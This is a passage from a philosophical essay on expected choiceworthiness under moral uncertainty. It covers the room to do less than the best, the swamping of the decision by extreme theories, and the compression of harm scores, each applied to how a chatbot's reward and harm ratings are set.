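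This defence supports rough estimates of severity much better than it supports learned harm scores. The full answer's harm score is 2, and it would have to exceed 13 for the partial answer to be chosen over it. The two scores would then differ by more than 12 points, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that fewer than about 6 people in a million would judge the partial answer more harmful. No realistic amount of human comparison data could establish a gap that large. It would be more informative to ask a few people whether the full answer is closer to twice as bad as the partial one or a hundred times as bad.

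### Room to do less than the best

Expected choiceworthiness has problems that better scores wouldn't solve. One is that it has trouble allowing people to do less than the best, which morality often seems to permit. Suppose you are confident that sacrificing your legs for the five strangers is admirable but optional, and give some credence to a theory that requires it. Kaczmarek and Lloyd object that maximizing expected choiceworthiness almost always selects a single option here, leaving you a choice only if two options tie.

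They trace the problem to measuring a reason's strength with a single number. A reason can have one strength when it counts towards requiring an act (its requiring strength) and another when it counts towards permitting it (its justifying strength). In their illustration, the reasons for rescuing the strangers have a strength of 5 in both roles. The reasons for keeping your legs have a requiring strength of only 0.5 but a justifying strength of 10. An option is permissible if its justifying strength is at least as great as the requiring strength of every alternative. Keeping your legs is therefore permissible because 10 is more than 5, and rescuing the strangers is permissible because 5 is more than 0.5.

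MacAskill and colleagues reply that their rule concerns only the strength of reasons. On most accounts, optional good deeds are special because they deserve praise or serve other people's interests, and this doesn't change their choiceworthiness. They allow that someone who disagrees might need a separate theory of what is permissible.

The objection also applies to training, where a reward gives each response a single number. A brief, adequate answer and a long, excellent one might both be permissible, but training favours whichever scores higher. The KL penalty preserves some variety, but it favours what the starting model tended to write, whether or not that is permissible.

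### When one theory swamps the rest

The other problem, which Makins calls "swamping", comes from the rule's sensitivity to high stakes. A theory that assigns large enough differences in choiceworthiness can decide the outcome even if it is almost certainly false. If the full answer had a severity of one million, a credence of about 3 in a million in the severity theory would be enough to rule that answer out.

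Compression would stop extreme theories from dominating the decision, because no harm score could rise far above 2. But the same ceiling applies to severe harms that nobody doubts, and it produces strange choices among catastrophes. Suppose a compressed scale gives 99 to an outcome that kills a thousand people and 100 to one that kills a million. Someone minimising the expected score would prefer a 98% chance of killing a million people to the certainty of killing a thousand.

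Ignoring very small probabilities is unsafe for a widely used chatbot. If each conversation carries a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a billion conversations would lead to about a thousand disasters.

Makins proposes that agents ask how much they would want an option if a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. The answers share a scale because they all come from one agent's preferences, and the agent can limit how much it cares about what an extreme theory treats as enormously important. For a chatbot, those preferences would presumably be the developer's. The resulting numbers would measure how much the developer wants to avoid a harm, and the people at risk might want to avoid it much more.
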